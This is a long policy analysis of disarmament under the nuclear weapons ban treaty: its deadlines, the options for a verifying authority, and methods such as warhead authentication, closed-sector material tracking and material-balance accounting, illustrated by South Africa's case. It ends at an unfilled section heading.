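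Before deciding, members should hear from relevant international technical agencies and from the Scientific Advisory Group, a panel of up to 15 experts that the same meeting created. The decision sets no date by which a state must submit a request, so a state that ran into trouble in its last year might have no meeting scheduled before its deadline.

The first meeting's decision on deadlines has no extension for host states. But under the Vienna Action Plan, a work programme adopted a day later and reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, members are to work out requirements for extension requests from hosts as well. The decision is the better guide, because Article 4 gave the first meeting the power to set the deadline, while the action plan only guides members' work. Still, a host that missed its deadline could cite the plan to argue for more time.

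Both limits follow the advice of the physicist Moritz Kütt, who studied past dismantlement with Zia Mian of Princeton University. In *Deadlines for nuclear-armed states and nuclear hosting states*, Kütt (2022) told the meeting that nuclear-armed states had dismantled about 110,000 weapons since 1945, or nearly 1,500 a year. At that rate, destroying the roughly 13,000 weapons that then existed would take less than a decade. He counted a weapon as destroyed once none of its components could be used in a weapon again.

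Recent dismantling rates are much lower. The Ban Monitor estimates that in 2022 the United States dismantled 184 warheads and Russia about 100. Russia then had some 1,400 retired warheads waiting, so at that pace it would need 14 years to dismantle these alone. Kütt responds that the same plants also maintain and modernise weapons, so a state that stopped doing so would have more capacity for dismantling. This is plausible, and the Ban Monitor also says ten years might be enough even for the United States and Russia. But a long-run average that includes the busiest years of the Cold War does not show how fast today's plants could work. Ten years looks like more than enough for a state with a few hundred warheads.

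Kütt supported allowing extensions because each nuclear-armed state has only one or two dismantlement plants, and a serious accident at one could upset the whole schedule.

The evidence for the 90-day removal deadline is more direct. Kütt examined earlier American and Soviet withdrawals from Cuba, East Germany, Taiwan, Hungary, South Korea and Greece, each of which took less than 90 days once the government had decided on it. He was considering five host states with about 100 weapons in all, and the Ban Monitor has since counted seven host states. These cases show that removal can be quick when the owner wants to leave, but they are weak evidence for how long it would take if the owner would rather stay.

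### A worked timetable

Suppose a state with 200 warheads deposits its ratification on 1 January 2028. The table shows the latest dates, assuming that the ten years run from the day the treaty binds the state and that it destroys its last weapon and completes the rest of its plan on the last permitted day.

| Date | Step | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | The state deposits its ratification | Art. 14 |
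| 31 March 2028 | The treaty binds it; its weapons leave operational status | 90 days after deposit, Art. 15(2) |
| 30 April 2028 | Declaration that it has nuclear weapons | 30 days, Art. 2 |
| 30 May 2028 | Elimination plan | 60 days, Art. 4(2) |
| By about May 2030 | Members vote on the plan | Next meeting, Art. 4(2) and 8(2) |
| 31 March 2038 | Last weapon destroyed; IAEA talks begin | Ten years, 2022 decision; Art. 4(3) |
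| 30 September 2039 | IAEA agreement in force | 18 months, Art. 4(3) |
| No date | Final declaration | Art. 4(3) |

The date of the vote is the hardest to predict. Members are supposed to meet every two years unless they agree otherwise. The first two meetings took place in June 2022 and November 2023. The third followed in March 2025, according to the United Nations' *Draft report of the third Meeting of States Parties* (2025), and the review conference in November and December 2026. The gaps have ranged from about 15 to 21 months. If a meeting ended just before the plan arrived, the state could wait until about May 2030 for the vote.

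A meeting two years after the review conference would fall in December 2028 and leave the authority only six months to negotiate. Article 4 has no provision for talks that are still going on when members meet. The plan would presumably wait for the following meeting, or for an extraordinary one. The Secretary-General must call an extraordinary meeting if one member requests it in writing and at least a third of members support the request. If no other state joined before then, a third would be 26 of 76 members.

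The state can start dismantling its weapons before the vote, and its duty to destroy them "as soon as possible" suggests that it should. But warheads it dismantled before inspectors arrived would be harder to account for later.

With the full five-year extension, the last weapon would be destroyed by 31 March 2043 and the IAEA agreement would enter into force by 30 September 2044, almost 17 years after ratification. If the ten years ran from a vote in May 2030, the last weapon could remain until May 2040, or May 2045 with the extension. The 2022 decision sets no time limit for factories, so a plan could give them later dates than the weapons, which would delay the IAEA agreement further.

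Each state's dates depend on its own ratification, not on another state's timetable. The Ban Monitor points out that armed states could still disarm together by committing to elimination under the TPNW through their own bilateral or multilateral arrangement.

### Where the procedure can fail

If members had not chosen an authority by 31 March 2028, they would have to hold an extraordinary meeting, but Article 4(6) does not say how soon. The state could still send its plan to the members on time, but it would have nobody to negotiate with.

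Members could name a body in a day, but preparing it to negotiate would take longer. The working group's chairs told the 2025 meeting that developing verification procedures was a "multi-year mission", and the Ban Monitor also expects members to need many years to agree on their approach. Meanwhile the weapons would, by the state's own account, be out of service, and part of the ten years would pass. The state could ask for an extension, but the delay would be hard to call unexpected because it is anticipated in the treaty.

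Article 4 requires members to approve the plan but does not say what happens if they reject it. The authority and the state could presumably revise the plan and present it again, which might take another two years. Meanwhile, the state would still have to keep its weapons out of service and destroy them as soon as possible, but without a binding schedule. Under Article 11, members could offer to mediate or recommend a time limit for settling the dispute, but they could not impose a penalty.

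This weakens the members' position, because refusing a poor plan would leave them with an armed member and no plan. They could reduce the risk by agreeing in advance on the minimum any plan must contain, so that a state would know before ratifying what they would accept.

If a state cannot pay for its own disarmament, the treaty does not oblige anyone else to pay. Under Article 9(3), the costs of verification, of destroying the weapons and of closing or converting the facilities "should be borne" by the state concerned. The first two paragraphs of the article, on the costs of meetings and paperwork, use "shall", so the disarming state is expected to pay but probably has no strict duty to. Article 7 gives every member the right to seek and receive help "where feasible". It also obliges members that can afford it to help countries harmed by nuclear use or testing, but not to pay for dismantling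 warheads.

Paying for disarmament is more likely to be a problem for North Korea or Pakistan than for France. In the 1990s the United States paid to dismantle missiles and silos in Ukraine, and a government outside the TPNW could do the same for a member. But a foreseeable lack of money would be a weak reason for an extension. It would be safest for the plan to include a budget and name the donors before members vote on it.

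Under Article 17, a member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain these events in its notice, but no other member has to agree with its judgement. Withdrawal takes effect 12 months after the Secretary-General receives the notice. If the state is a party to an armed conflict at that point, it remains bound until the conflict ends.

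Suppose the state in the example won approval in December 2028 and destroyed 25 warheads a year from January 2029. If it gave notice of withdrawal on 1 January 2031 and followed its plan during the notice period, it would leave the treaty a year later with 125 warheads. It would probably not yet have an IAEA agreement under Article 4(3), since talks need not start until it completes the plan.

Even a state that had finished disarming could leave the TPNW. The NPT would not forbid any of its five recognized nuclear-weapon states to rearm, because they would keep that status after disarming. Article 4(3) of the TPNW requires a disarmed state to maintain its safeguards only while it is a member. To keep inspectors in the country, members would have to insist on an IAEA agreement that stays in force even if the state withdraws.

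## Choosing the authority that verifies

The elimination plan, the inspections and the report to members all depend on a body that the treaty does not name. Article 4(6) (reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies) requires members to "designate" one or more competent international authorities to negotiate and verify the irreversible end of a state's nuclear-weapon programme, but it sets no deadline. If members have not chosen an authority before the treaty becomes binding on a state that has nuclear weapons, or had them after 7 July 2017, the UN Secretary-General must call an extraordinary meeting.

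Members took up the question at their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, with the help of a working paper, Brazil and Mexico's *Designation of a Competent International Authority/Authorities* (2022). The two governments drew four tasks for the authority from the text:

- negotiate a binding, time-bound elimination plan with each state that joins while armed;
- submit that plan to the next meeting of members for approval;
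- work with a state that disarmed before joining, to verify that its programme is irreversibly gone, and report to members;
- verify the elimination of weapons programmes, including the closure or conversion of all related facilities.

Presenting a plan to 75 governments takes different skills from searching a closed warhead factory, and Brazil and Mexico left open whether members should name one body to do everything or several. They also noted that the treaty requires members to "designate" an authority, which lets them choose a new agency, an existing one or a combination, whereas "establish" would have required them to create one.

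Article 4 leaves other questions open, including how far the authority may negotiate on members' behalf, what its reports must contain, whom it answers to and what inspection capabilities it needs. Brazil and Mexico called this lack of detail a virtue because later meetings can adapt the arrangements to circumstances. They saw the years before any nuclear-armed state joins as time to prepare without rushing.

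The flexibility helps members only if they use it before such a state joins. The extraordinary meeting takes place after the treaty binds the new member, so that state would help choose its own inspectors. If the others insisted on consensus, it could hold out for a weak authority. If members had already named an authority, the state would have to decide whether to ratify on those terms.

Brazil and Mexico proposed that members agree first on the kind of verification they want, then on the extent of the authority's mandate, and finally on its structure. This order is sensible, because negotiators cannot bargain over inspection rights without knowing what the inspectors need. But it delays the choice of an authority until after technical work that could take many years.

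### Five options

Before the Vienna meeting, specialists had made two proposals. Thomas Shea, who had worked in the IAEA's safeguards department for more than 24 years, argued in *On Creating the TPNW Verification System* (2020) for a new agency that would answer only to the treaty's members. Patton, Philippe and Mian, in *Fit for Purpose* (2019), preferred to start with two small bodies and enlarge them as needed. At the third meeting of members, in March 2025, several governments favoured the IAEA for much of the work, and Austria wanted the test-ban organisation to monitor the ban on testing. The table compares these options and a mixture of them.

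| Option | Legal mandate | Expertise | Weapon secrets | Independence from nuclear-armed states | Cost and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Its statute probably allows the work, but it can refuse | Strong on nuclear material, weak on warheads and military sites | Only inspectors from the five nuclear-weapon states see them | Low | Cheaper and faster than a new agency |
| New agency | Members would write it | None at first | No procedures yet | High until armed states join | Most expensive and slowest |
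| Body that grows by stages | Members would write it in steps | Scientific advice first, inspectors later | No procedures yet | High until armed states join | Cheap at first; cost rises when a state joins |
| Test-ban organisation | It can make agreements although its treaty is not in force | Explosions and test sites | Rarely needed to detect a test | Moderate | Cheap, since its sensors already exist |
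| Mixture | A separate agreement with each body | Combines existing skills | Depends on the inspection method | Depends on who leads | Between the IAEA and a new agency |

### The IAEA

Shea states "categorically" that the IAEA could in principle carry out every technical task in Article 4(6). Patton and colleagues also conclude that the agency's statute allows the work. The IAEA may apply safeguards at a state's request or under a multilateral arrangement, and the statute ties its activities to United Nations policies that further disarmament under safeguards. But TPNW members cannot direct the IAEA, which has its own membership and board and could decline the role or delay a decision. It sent no representative to the 2017 negotiations, although the conference president had invited it.

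The IAEA has taken on a new treaty quickly before. In April 1970, soon after the NPT entered into force, its board created a committee to work out safeguards for the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon members, and the model agreement was ready by March 1971. But the committee was drafting rules for civilian nuclear material, which the agency already knew how to inspect.

The agency has less experience with warheads. According to Patton and colleagues, its experience with weapons programmes is limited to those at an early stage or already given up by the state. It also worked with the United States and Russia from 1996 to 2002 on ways to verify material from dismantled weapons. In South Africa its inspectors gradually accounted for the fissile material, but the same approach would leave much larger uncertainties in a country with an older and more varied programme. The agency has no standard procedures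 for military sites, and its few visits to them, such as those to Iran's Parchin complex, followed special arrangements with the government concerned.

Kütt, who sits on the treaty's Scientific Advisory Group, gave the 2025 meeting a sense of how much lies outside the agency's usual work. In the United Nations transcript he divides a weapons programme into six parts:

- the government offices that supply its budget, staff and laws;
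- the fuel cycle that produces fissile material;
- the manufacture of components;
- the research, assembly and testing that turn components into weapons;
- the transport and other systems needed to use them;
- the delivery systems, such as missiles.

IAEA safeguards in non-nuclear-weapon states deal with the fuel cycle. The agency would need new methods, or a partner, for most of the rest.

The IAEA's handling of secrets seems at first to be a strong reason not to choose it, because it shares sensitive information about nuclear weapons only with inspectors from the five nuclear-weapon states. Patton and colleagues point out that North Korea, Israel, India or Pakistan might join the TPNW before any of those five. American, British, Chinese, French and Russian inspectors would then handle the most sensitive part of verification for a treaty their governments reject.

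A new agency would have the same problem. Its first inspectors would come from countries such as Austria and Mexico, which have promised under the NPT not to seek or receive help in making nuclear weapons, so an armed state could not safely show them a warhead design either. The solution lies in the method of inspection, and New Zealand told the 2025 meeting about a model, developed at UNIDIR and Princeton, in which inspectors track fissile material without seeing any weapon designs. If the model works, secrecy is no longer a reason to avoid the IAEA, but if it fails, the problem remains whichever authority is chosen.

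A more serious objection concerns who controls the IAEA. Its board and general conference include states that may never join the TPNW, and it takes mandates from the UN Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states have vetoes. Shea doubts that TPNW members could control disarmament work inside this structure. Patton and colleagues go further, arguing that the five dominate the agency's decision-making and that this would cast doubt on the fairness and legitimacy of making the IAEA the sole authority.

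Shea adds six other reasons for choosing a different body. He fears that disarmament would compete for attention with the agency's programmes on nuclear power, health and safety, and that involving more military staff in its daily work could harm its other missions. He also warns that the new role might damage the consensus behind the agency's checks on the spread of nuclear weapons, which depends partly on money and technical help from nuclear-armed states. This last reason deserves the most weight, since the treaty's members have little to gain from a disarmament inspectorate that weakens the inspections they already rely on.

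His other three reasons are weaker. He notes that the IAEA has no provision for "challenge" inspections, which would let inspectors follow up signs of hidden warheads, but an elimination plan is a separate binding agreement and could grant that access. Equipment would have to protect the state against espionage and still give inspectors confidence that its readings were genuine, but this would burden a new agency as much as the IAEA. His concern about controversy applies to tasks that Article 4(6) does not include, such as reducing the risk of nuclear conflict, which he would like the authority to take on.

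### A new agency

Shea calls his proposed body the International Nuclear Disarmament Agency, or INDA. It would look for undeclared warheads and weapon components, check how many weapons a state had ever built and where they were, certify the closure of weapons plants, and verify non-explosive military uses of fissile material, such as submarine fuel. The IAEA would continue its usual work on nuclear material, take charge of the material recovered from warheads, and estimate how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium the state had produced. The two bodies would share the search for secret weapons factories and the conversion of known ones.

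Even the main advocate of a new agency would give the IAEA a large role. He disagrees with the IAEA's supporters mainly over who should inspect the weapons and who should answer to TPNW members for the result. The tasks he would have the two bodies share are among the most difficult. If inspectors missed a hidden factory, each body could blame the other, unless their agreement made one of them responsible for the final judgement.

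Shea expects nuclear-armed governments to join only if they see some benefit to their own security, so he would also have INDA work on preventing accidents, unauthorised use and nuclear terrorism. He suggests that its inspectors hold exercises in armed states before those states commit themselves. A government could also place some warheads or components under temporary monitoring while keeping the right to take them back. Pairs or groups of rivals could verify the most sensitive steps among themselves.

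These ideas would give armed states a reason to deal with the agency early, but they conflict with the independence that is the main argument for creating it. An armed state that cares about its influence over inspections might prefer the IAEA, where it probably already has a seat, to a body run by governments that voted to outlaw its weapons. Members would have to decide how much influence to offer such a state before it had given up anything. One answer is to follow the treaty's rules, which give an armed state that joins the same vote as every other member.

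The practical obstacle is funding the agency. Under Article 9, a disarming state should pay for verifying the elimination of its weapons, but there would be no such state while the agency was being set up. The treaty's members would have to pay for its staff, laboratories and training before it had any warheads to inspect.

### Growing by stages

Patton and colleagues designed their proposal around this difficulty. Members would first create an implementation support unit, a small secretariat typical of treaties without their own inspectors, and a board of scientists, which treaties with complicated verification usually have. The unit would build relations with organisations such as the IAEA while the board worked on methods. If a nuclear-armed state decided to join, the unit and board would grow into a standing organisation that would coordinate inspectors recruited for the occasion.

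They expected armed states to contest the treaty's influence inside existing institutions, at least at first. New bodies would give members a place to develop their goals and methods without those states' permission. Brazil and Mexico cited this study when they recommended that the Vienna meeting take an "incremental approach". Their paper treated a support unit as a possible later step. The meeting created the advisory half of the design, the Scientific Advisory Group.

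The staged approach costs little and builds expertise useful under any of the other options. Its weak point is the last stage, because a group of scientists can write procedures but cannot become an inspectorate in the 90 days between a state's ratification and the treaty taking effect for that state. Recruiting inspectors, clearing them for access and buying equipment would have to start when a government first showed interest, and members would need to agree in advance on which sign of interest would trigger this work. Without an agreed trigger, the body could still be preparing when a state joined.

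### The test-ban organisation

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions. Its treaty is not in force, but its preparatory commission has legal standing and can make agreements with other bodies. Austria told the 2025 meeting that members should designate the CTBTO to verify the TPNW's ban on testing, and suggested that the review conference could announce this as a major result.

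The proposal would cost little and would connect two treaties whose supporters largely overlap. But it does not quite fit Article 4(6), which concerns the elimination of weapons programmes, not the testing ban in Article 1. Members would probably have to rely on their general power under Article 8 to decide other matters consistent with the treaty. The proposal would also not help find anyone to perform the four tasks that Brazil and Mexico listed.

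The choice of authority could also affect the dispute over what the treaty means by a "test". The CTBTO's sensors detect only explosions, so if members made it the sole verifier of the testing ban, they would in practice be checking compliance with the narrower reading of the ban, not Cuba's broader one. They could state in their decision that the question remains open.

Patton and colleagues suggest a different job for the organisation, one that does belong under Article 4. It could help verify the dismantling of test sites and analyse samples from them to confirm that a state really exploded the weapons it reports having exploded. A state could otherwise hide warheads by declaring them used up in old tests, and an inspectorate with no experience of test sites would find such claims hard to check.

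### Combining them

The governments that spoke in 2025 mostly leaned towards a combination. South Africa wanted members to rely on existing structures first and add whatever the TPNW needed. Mexico called collaboration with the IAEA essential and wanted relevant organisations to contribute money and skills. Indonesia came closest to choosing a single body, saying the IAEA already had the mandate, capability and legal framework for disarmament verification, but it also supported a role for the CTBTO.

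Mexico's hope about funding may be hard to fulfil. The IAEA's members approve its budget, and they include the United States, Russia and other states with nuclear weapons. Those states could refuse to pay for work under a treaty they oppose, in which case the work would depend on voluntary contributions, as many of the agency's programmes already do.

The inspection model that New Zealand described would also involve two bodies. The IAEA would monitor a closed area holding all of the state's fissile material, while a TPNW inspectorate would check that the rest of the weapons complex contained none. Zia Mian, who spoke for the Scientific Advisory Group, accepted a central role for the IAEA on weapons and materials but said that eliminating a programme would also require laws and administrative measures to close institutions and deal with the people who worked in them. He advised members to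 bring in legal and administrative specialists and to link this work to Article 5, which obliges each member to put the treaty into effect at home.

Dividing the work among several bodies looks like the most practical choice. The IAEA would handle nuclear material, the CTBTO would help with test sites, and a body controlled by TPNW members would deal with warheads and factories and combine the findings. But none of these arrangements provides a negotiator. The IAEA negotiates safeguards agreements on its own behalf, and neither it nor the CTBTO has experience negotiating the elimination of a government's arsenal on behalf of other states.

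Treaty members will need an authority to negotiate with an armed state before they need inspectors. The state must submit its plan within 60 days of becoming bound, and talks on the plan follow at once, but inspections of its factories can wait until there is a plan to carry out. A small standing committee with access to technical advice could handle the negotiations at little cost. Members could designate it without settling who inspects, because Article 4(6) allows several authorities, but they would still have to tell it the minimum level of inspection to insist on.

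Members could also ask the IAEA now whether it would accept a role, and on what terms. A refusal would be much less damaging while no nuclear-armed state was waiting for an answer.

### From Vienna to the 2026 review conference

The Vienna meeting did not choose an authority, and Brazil and Mexico had advised against choosing one there. They had asked each member to name a contact point within 60 days and proposed an informal working group of diplomats, scientists and campaigners that would continue between meetings. Members created such a group, and Actions 15 to 18 of the Vienna Action Plan cover its subject. New Zealand has co-chaired it since then, first with Mexico and later with Malaysia.

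In 2023 the group settled on a list of key questions. Over the next two years the co-chairs consulted specialists on those questions, then presented their report at the March 2025 meeting. All the experts they consulted thought nuclear disarmament could be verified safely with existing tools. The co-chairs set out six further lines of inquiry but did not propose a body to designate when they presented the report. South Africa noted that the report included, as a question for later discussion, whether the IAEA should take a central role in helping states implement the treaty and checking compliance through safeguards.

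After three years, members therefore understood verification better but had not narrowed their choice of institution. The co-chairs expected any armed state that joined to be eager to prove that it had changed, so they described verification under the TPNW as cooperative, unlike the inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated as adversaries. If they are right, the authority can be small and rely largely on the IAEA, because it only has to help a willing state demonstrate its good faith. If the state might hide warheads, the authority needs Shea's challenge inspections and enough independence to accuse a member of cheating. The co-chairs did expect inspections to be highly intrusive. Members would be safer giving the authority the powers it would need to inspect a less willing state, since a cooperative one would lose little by accepting them.

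New Zealand also paid for studies led by Nick Ritchie at the University of York. One study described options for the competent international authority. Another examined what the duty to "cooperate" means in international law. The meaning matters because Article 4(1) requires a state that disarms before joining to cooperate with the authority, but does not list any places that inspectors may enter. The broader the legal meaning of cooperation, the less the authority would have to bargain for access. New Zealand said that York would publish the studies in time for the review conference.

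Verification work was also going on outside the treaty. Thailand welcomed a General Assembly resolution to explore the idea of a group of scientific and technical experts on disarmament verification. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the United States launched in 2015 with some 25 countries, has developed methods for monitoring the dismantling of warheads. TPNW members can use such results whichever authority they choose, at much lower cost than repeating the research.

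ICAN wanted the 2026 review conference to advance verification on a simple, modest basis that could expand later. ICAN and South Africa both wanted members to renew the working group's mandate. According to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), the conference ended on 4 December with a political declaration and nine decisions, all adopted by consensus.

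According to Jiji Press' *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕*, a Japanese report on the close of the conference, members agreed to form a special committee on the trust fund for victims and promised more "constructive dialogue" with nuclear-armed states. Neither this report nor the Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times mentions a decision on Article 4.

That silence does not establish what the nine decisions contain. Reporters could easily have passed over a renewed mandate for the working group, or even Austria's plan for the CTBTO. They would have been less likely to miss the choice of a body to verify the elimination of arsenals, which would have been the treaty's largest step on disarmament since members set the deadlines in 2022. The designation most likely remains open, but only the conference's final document can confirm this, and advisers to governments considering membership should check it.

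The next regular meeting will take place in New York in the last week of November 2028, according to Jiji Press, with Indonesia as chair. If members waited until then to choose an authority, they would be about eight months late for an armed state that ratified on 1 January 2028.

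## Verifying that an arsenal is gone

Whichever body the treaty's members choose, its inspectors will have to establish that the objects a state destroys are real nuclear weapons and that the state has not kept others. Since the 1990s, most researchers have worked on the first task. The second is harder, but inspectors may be able to do much of it without examining any warheads.

### Recognising a warhead without learning its design

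A government that wanted to cheat could hand over a dummy, let inspectors watch its destruction and keep the real weapon. To rule this out, inspectors have to measure the object, but the most convincing measurements reveal information that no nuclear-armed state wants foreigners to have. Plutonium gives off neutrons and gamma rays, and a detailed record of them shows roughly how much plutonium there is, which isotopes it contains and what surrounds it. An expert could use this to infer some of the weapon's design.

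Inspectors have two main methods of *authentication*, which means confirming that a warhead is genuine. An attribute measurement checks a few agreed properties, such as whether the object contains weapons-grade plutonium and whether the plutonium exceeds a certain mass. A template measurement compares the object with another that both sides already accept as a real warhead. In both methods, the raw data go into an *information barrier*, a closed electronic system that shows the inspectors only a pass or a fail.

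The IAEA, Russia and the United States worked on an attribute system between 1996 and 2002. Such a system uses an information barrier to hide the raw measurements and show inspectors only whether an item passes. *Watch them go* (Podvig and Snyder, 2019), a study for UNIDIR, explains why governments have not come to trust these systems. The host worries that the barrier secretly stores the raw data. The inspectors worry that a hidden switch could produce a pass for an empty container. Up to 2019, no state had exposed a classified item to a barrier that it had not built under its own full control, and Russia and the United States explicitly rejected barriers in an agreement on disposing of surplus plutonium.

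Verification faces technical problems as well as problems of trust. Highly enriched uranium gives off so little radiation that a detector cannot measure its attributes passively. The equipment has to fire neutrons or gamma rays at the object, and at the time of the study nobody had combined such equipment with an information barrier. Mass thresholds are another problem. One system that grew out of the 1996–2002 work could confirm only that a container held more than 2 kg of plutonium. Containers at Russia's Mayak storage site can hold two spheres of 2 kg each, so inspectors using that system could confirm only about half of the plutonium there.

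Even perfect warhead authentication would not cover most of the material available for weapons. Podvig and Snyder estimated that the 9,330 warheads then in military stockpiles held only about a fifth of the highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium technically available for weapons, and that the rest was enough for more than 40,000 more warheads.

### A closed sector and an open one

The alternative is to give up on authentication and track the fissile material. In *Deferred Verification*, Podvig (2018) assumes that armed states will never open deployed warheads, warhead components or other classified material to inspectors, and looks for a way to check a state's declaration without that access. He worked out the scheme with Joseph Rodgers at UNIDIR, and physicists at Princeton University developed it further. The scheme would defer measuring the material until this would no longer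 reveal secrets, but it would set the rules for measurement from the start, whereas the TPNW has put off the rules themselves.

Podvig later adapted the idea to a state that joins the TPNW while armed, as he describes in *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2025), an annotated list of his studies. In that setting the procedure would run roughly like this:

1. The state gathers all its warheads, components and other classified material in a small number of guarded sites, the closed sector. Everything else in the country is the open sector.
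2. It declares the total amount of plutonium and of highly enriched uranium in the closed sector. Inspectors measure nothing at this point.
3. Inspectors guard the boundary, so that no material crosses it without a record, and check that the open sector holds no fissile material outside safeguards.
4. The state dismantles its warheads inside, in private, and converts the metal into a form that no longer reveals a shape or a recipe.
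5. When converted material leaves, inspectors measure it accurately and subtract it from the declared total. It then goes into safeguarded storage, reactor fuel or waste.
6. When the account reaches zero, inspectors enter the closed sector and confirm that it is empty.

The open sector includes civilian reactors and the plants that once made plutonium or enriched uranium for weapons. Inspectors could go anywhere in it, and all the material there would be under safeguards, according to *Deferred Verification* (2021), a set of slides from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

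Suppose a state puts 200 warheads into its closed sector, each with 4 kg of plutonium, and declares 800 kg at the start. If only 780 kg has come out when the sector is emptied years later, 20 kg is missing, or five warheads' worth. Some plutonium sticks to equipment or goes out with waste, but inspectors can measure those residues when the state dismantles the conversion plant.

This approach solves the secrecy problem, since inspectors from any country could do the work without handling anything classified. They would know only that the declared material had left the weapons programme, not how many warheads the state had destroyed. Removing the material arguably matters more, though Article 4 refers to eliminating weapons.

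A cheating state could smuggle a warhead across the boundary, probably in shielding thick enough to hide the radiation. Heavy shielding also blocks some natural background radiation, so detectors at the gate can look for a drop, and X-ray scanners can show dense objects. The state could also move material out just before the final inspection and back afterwards, so the guard on the boundary has to continue until inspectors have finished inside.

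The simplest way to cheat is to withhold some warheads. If the state in the example owned 205 warheads, left five in a military store elsewhere and declared 800 kg, its account would balance. Detection would then depend on whether the inspectors could find the other 20 kg. Shea considers access to such hidden stores one of the most difficult challenges in verifying the TPNW.

Another weakness is that disposing of surplus material can take longer than the treaty's ten years. The Russian and American disposal programmes were planned to take 20 to 25 years, mainly because reactors and repositories have limited capacity. For 34 tonnes of surplus plutonium, the United States considered options costing between $16 billion and $58 billion, with completion between 2046 and 2060. Conversion plants limit the pace even if the material only goes into storage. A large state could therefore destroy its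 last warhead within the ten years and still have tonnes of plutonium metal in the closed sector that no inspector had measured and that a new government could take back.

### The material balance

To judge whether a state has put everything in, inspectors have to work out how much it ever made. They take the plutonium that its reactors and processing plants produced, subtract what it used up or lost, and compare the remainder with what they can measure:

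material in doubt = produced − (exploded in tests + burnt in reactors + lost in waste + decayed) − measured stock

Imports and exports are also part of the sum. James Acton, a physicist who works on nuclear policy, notes in lecture slides that nobody can verify the terms in brackets with any accuracy, even if the state has good figures of its own.

Acton's slides compare the British and American accounts of their own plutonium stocks. Britain should have had 3.22 tonnes according to its records but measured 3.51 tonnes, about 9% more. The United States should have had 102.3 tonnes but measured 99.5, almost 3% less. Acton concludes that even a state with good intentions and honest accounting would be unsure of at least a few per cent of its production.

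Converting kilograms into a number of warheads requires the mass per warhead, which is secret. Podvig and Snyder estimate that 9,330 warheads contain 37 tonnes of plutonium, or about 4 kg each. Their total almost certainly rests on an assumed average, so 4 kg is a convention among independent analysts, not a measured value. The table applies this figure to the two real gaps and to two invented states with more accurate records.

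| Case | Plutonium | Share in doubt | Amount in doubt | Warheads at 4 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented small stock | 3 t | 3% | 90 kg | about 22 |
| Invented large stock | 100 t | 1% | 1 t | about 250 |
| Britain, books against measurement | 3.22 t | 9% (surplus) | 290 kg | about 72 |
| United States, books against measurement | 102.3 t | 3% (shortfall) | 2.8 t | about 700 |

The IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium as enough for one bomb. Using that amount would halve every number in the last column, which would still leave the American figure at 350 bombs. The American uranium accounts were off by only 0.5%, but that was 3.2 tonnes, enough for about 160 warheads at the roughly 20 kg each that Podvig and Snyder's figures imply.

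These figures should not be read as counts of hidden weapons, because plant operators in the 1940s and 1950s measured badly and plutonium stays behind in pipes and waste drums. Britain's surplus suggests incomplete records rather than theft. But a surplus should not reassure inspectors much. A state that made more material than its records show may have made more still, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has declared all of it.

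The doubt grows with the total amount of material a country has ever produced, whatever the present size of its arsenal. A state that has cut its arsenal from thousands of warheads to 200 leaves as much doubt as if it still had thousands. Smaller programmes therefore leave less doubt. Podvig and Snyder estimated in 2019 that Pakistan had 310 kg of separated plutonium and North Korea 40 kg. A 3% error would be 9 kg for Pakistan, enough for about two warheads, and far less than one warhead's worth for North Korea. Both also have enriched uranium, and 3% of Pakistan's 3.6 tonnes would be enough for about five warheads. China, with 2.9 tonnes of plutonium, is close to the small stock in the table.

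One way inspectors can narrow the gap is *nuclear archaeology*. Neutrons slowly change trace elements in a reactor's structure, so samples of its graphite, for instance, show roughly how much plutonium it made over its life, without relying on the operator's logbooks. Records also help. Canada separated about 17 kg of plutonium early in its programme and later made about 250 kg for the United States, still inside spent fuel. A former IAEA official recalled that the records Canada submitted ran to more than 300,000 pages. Judging by American and British experience, a nuclear-armed state would need several years to compile its own account, so it would have to start long before it ratified.

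To make those records more trustworthy, Philippe and Mian suggest that the state document the whole history of its programme in digital form at the outset and publish a cryptographic commitment to it. The commitment is a kind of fingerprint that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone altered them. The state could then release the records piece by piece as inspectors needed them. A government could still falsify the records beforehand, but it would have to invent decades of consistent entries without knowing which ones inspectors would later compare with samples.

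How much doubt is tolerable depends on who else is armed. Acton's slides pose this as a question for Jerome Wiesner, an adviser to President Kennedy, who argued that inspection has to become stricter as arsenals shrink. If China disarmed but hid 22 warheads, they would make little difference against an American arsenal of thousands, but they would matter a great deal if no other state had any. The first state to join the TPNW could therefore reasonably face a looser standard than the last, and members could set each state's standard in its elimination plan.

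### South Africa

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons, destroyed them and then let inspectors check. It finished dismantling its six bombs in secret, joined the NPT in 1991, accepted comprehensive safeguards and declared its nuclear material. It did not tell the IAEA about the bombs until President F. W. de Klerk announced them to parliament in March 1993. Inspectors therefore never saw a South African weapon or had to authenticate one.

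David Albright and Andrea Stricker estimated in 2016 that South Africa had made about 990 kg of highly enriched uranium, of which some 480 kg was in the weapons programme. The agency tested South Africa's declaration with a material balance. Natural uranium contains a known share of uranium-235, so the amount of uranium-235 that entered the enrichment plants had to equal the amount that left in the enriched product and the depleted waste. In 1992 the agency reported apparent discrepancies, which meant that the country might have produced more highly enriched uranium than it had declared.

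Inspectors went back to the operating records, took measurements and interviewed staff. The government let them visit any site they asked about, including undeclared ones. In September 1993 the agency reported that the declared amount was consistent with what the main plant could have made, given the usual uncertainties in such data. The discrepancy had shrunk to within the margin of error but had not disappeared, and the inspectors never proved that every kilogram was present.

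Philippe and Mian point out that analysis of archives was central to verifying South Africa's disarmament. South Africa had dismantled its weapons in secret but kept careful records of the material, so inspectors could later reconstruct what they had not seen. Philippe and Mian want TPNW members to make explicit that any state disarming before it joins is expected to keep such records.

The case was also about as easy as a real one can be. The programme was small, most of the weapons material came from one plant, the staff were still alive and the government had good reasons to end its isolation. An uncertainty of 3% on 990 kg is about 30 kg, slightly more than the IAEA's figure for one bomb. Even with similar goodwill, the same method applied to American or Russian production would leave an uncertainty equal to the material in hundreds of warheads.

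### Trials in the field

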